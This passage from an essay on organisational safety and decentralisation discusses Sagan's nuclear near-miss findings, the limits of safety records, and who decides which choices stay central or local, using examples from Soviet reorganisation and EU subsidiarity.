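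Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two views on the safety record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and sided largely with Perrow. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway. A safety measure had created a new danger. Sagan also found that officials had reasons to hide such incidents, which made it hard to learn from them.

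Perrow's supporters add that a carrier isn't as tightly coupled as a reactor, since a pilot can abort a landing and try again. A good record is also weak evidence about rare disasters, because a system with a 2% risk of disaster each year has a 55% chance of getting through 30 years without one. The Berkeley studies show convincingly that authority can move quickly between ranks, but not that this is enough for safety where people can't practise the emergency. La Porte himself did not claim that it would prevent every accident.

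Reserves and barriers can sometimes loosen the coupling, which gives local people time to investigate. For the districts, this could mean storing enough seed to replant after an unfamiliar blight, instead of trying to write a quarantine rule for it in advance.

### Who draws the boundaries

Somebody still has to decide that the choice of seed is a local matter and quarantine a national one. That decision is centralised, and whoever makes it has limited knowledge too. The ministry needs to know how much the soils differ to see that seed should be chosen locally, but this is part of the local knowledge it lacks. It may also prefer to keep decisions for itself.

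In *The Price of Governance*, Yu (2018) treats district size as a calculation that weighs the loss from poor coordination against the cost of supervision. This works in a simulation, where the program can try every size and measure the results. But a government can't redraw its districts hundreds of times, and it has to decide how much weight to give the loss and the cost before anyone knows how large either is.

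The best division of decisions can also change over time. If a new seed turns out to carry a disease, one district's choice of seed starts to threaten the others, and the ministry has a reason to take the decision back. Competition puts some pressure on companies to make such changes. Governments face less of this pressure, and politics can undo a change whether or not it worked. In the late 1950s, Khrushchev reorganised the Soviet economy from industrial ministries into regional units. According to Qian and colleagues, the old structure returned after other Soviet leaders removed him.

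A decision wrongly left to the parts is easier to notice than one wrongly kept at the centre. When ten districts choose for themselves, everyone can compare their harvests and see whether the mill is in trouble, but when the ministry chooses for all of them, nobody sees what they would have done. The ministry could find out by letting two districts decide for themselves for a few seasons, although it would have to avoid picking the two most likely to please it.

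The parts can also have a formal right to challenge a boundary. Under the European Union's principle of subsidiarity, the Union should act in areas it shares with its members only where they can't achieve the aim well enough themselves. National parliaments can object that a proposed law breaks this principle, and since 2009 the European Commission has had to review the proposal if the objections reach a threshold, normally a third of the parliaments' votes. They reached it three times between 2012 and 2016. The Commission withdrew the first proposal, while denying that it broke the principle, and kept the other two.
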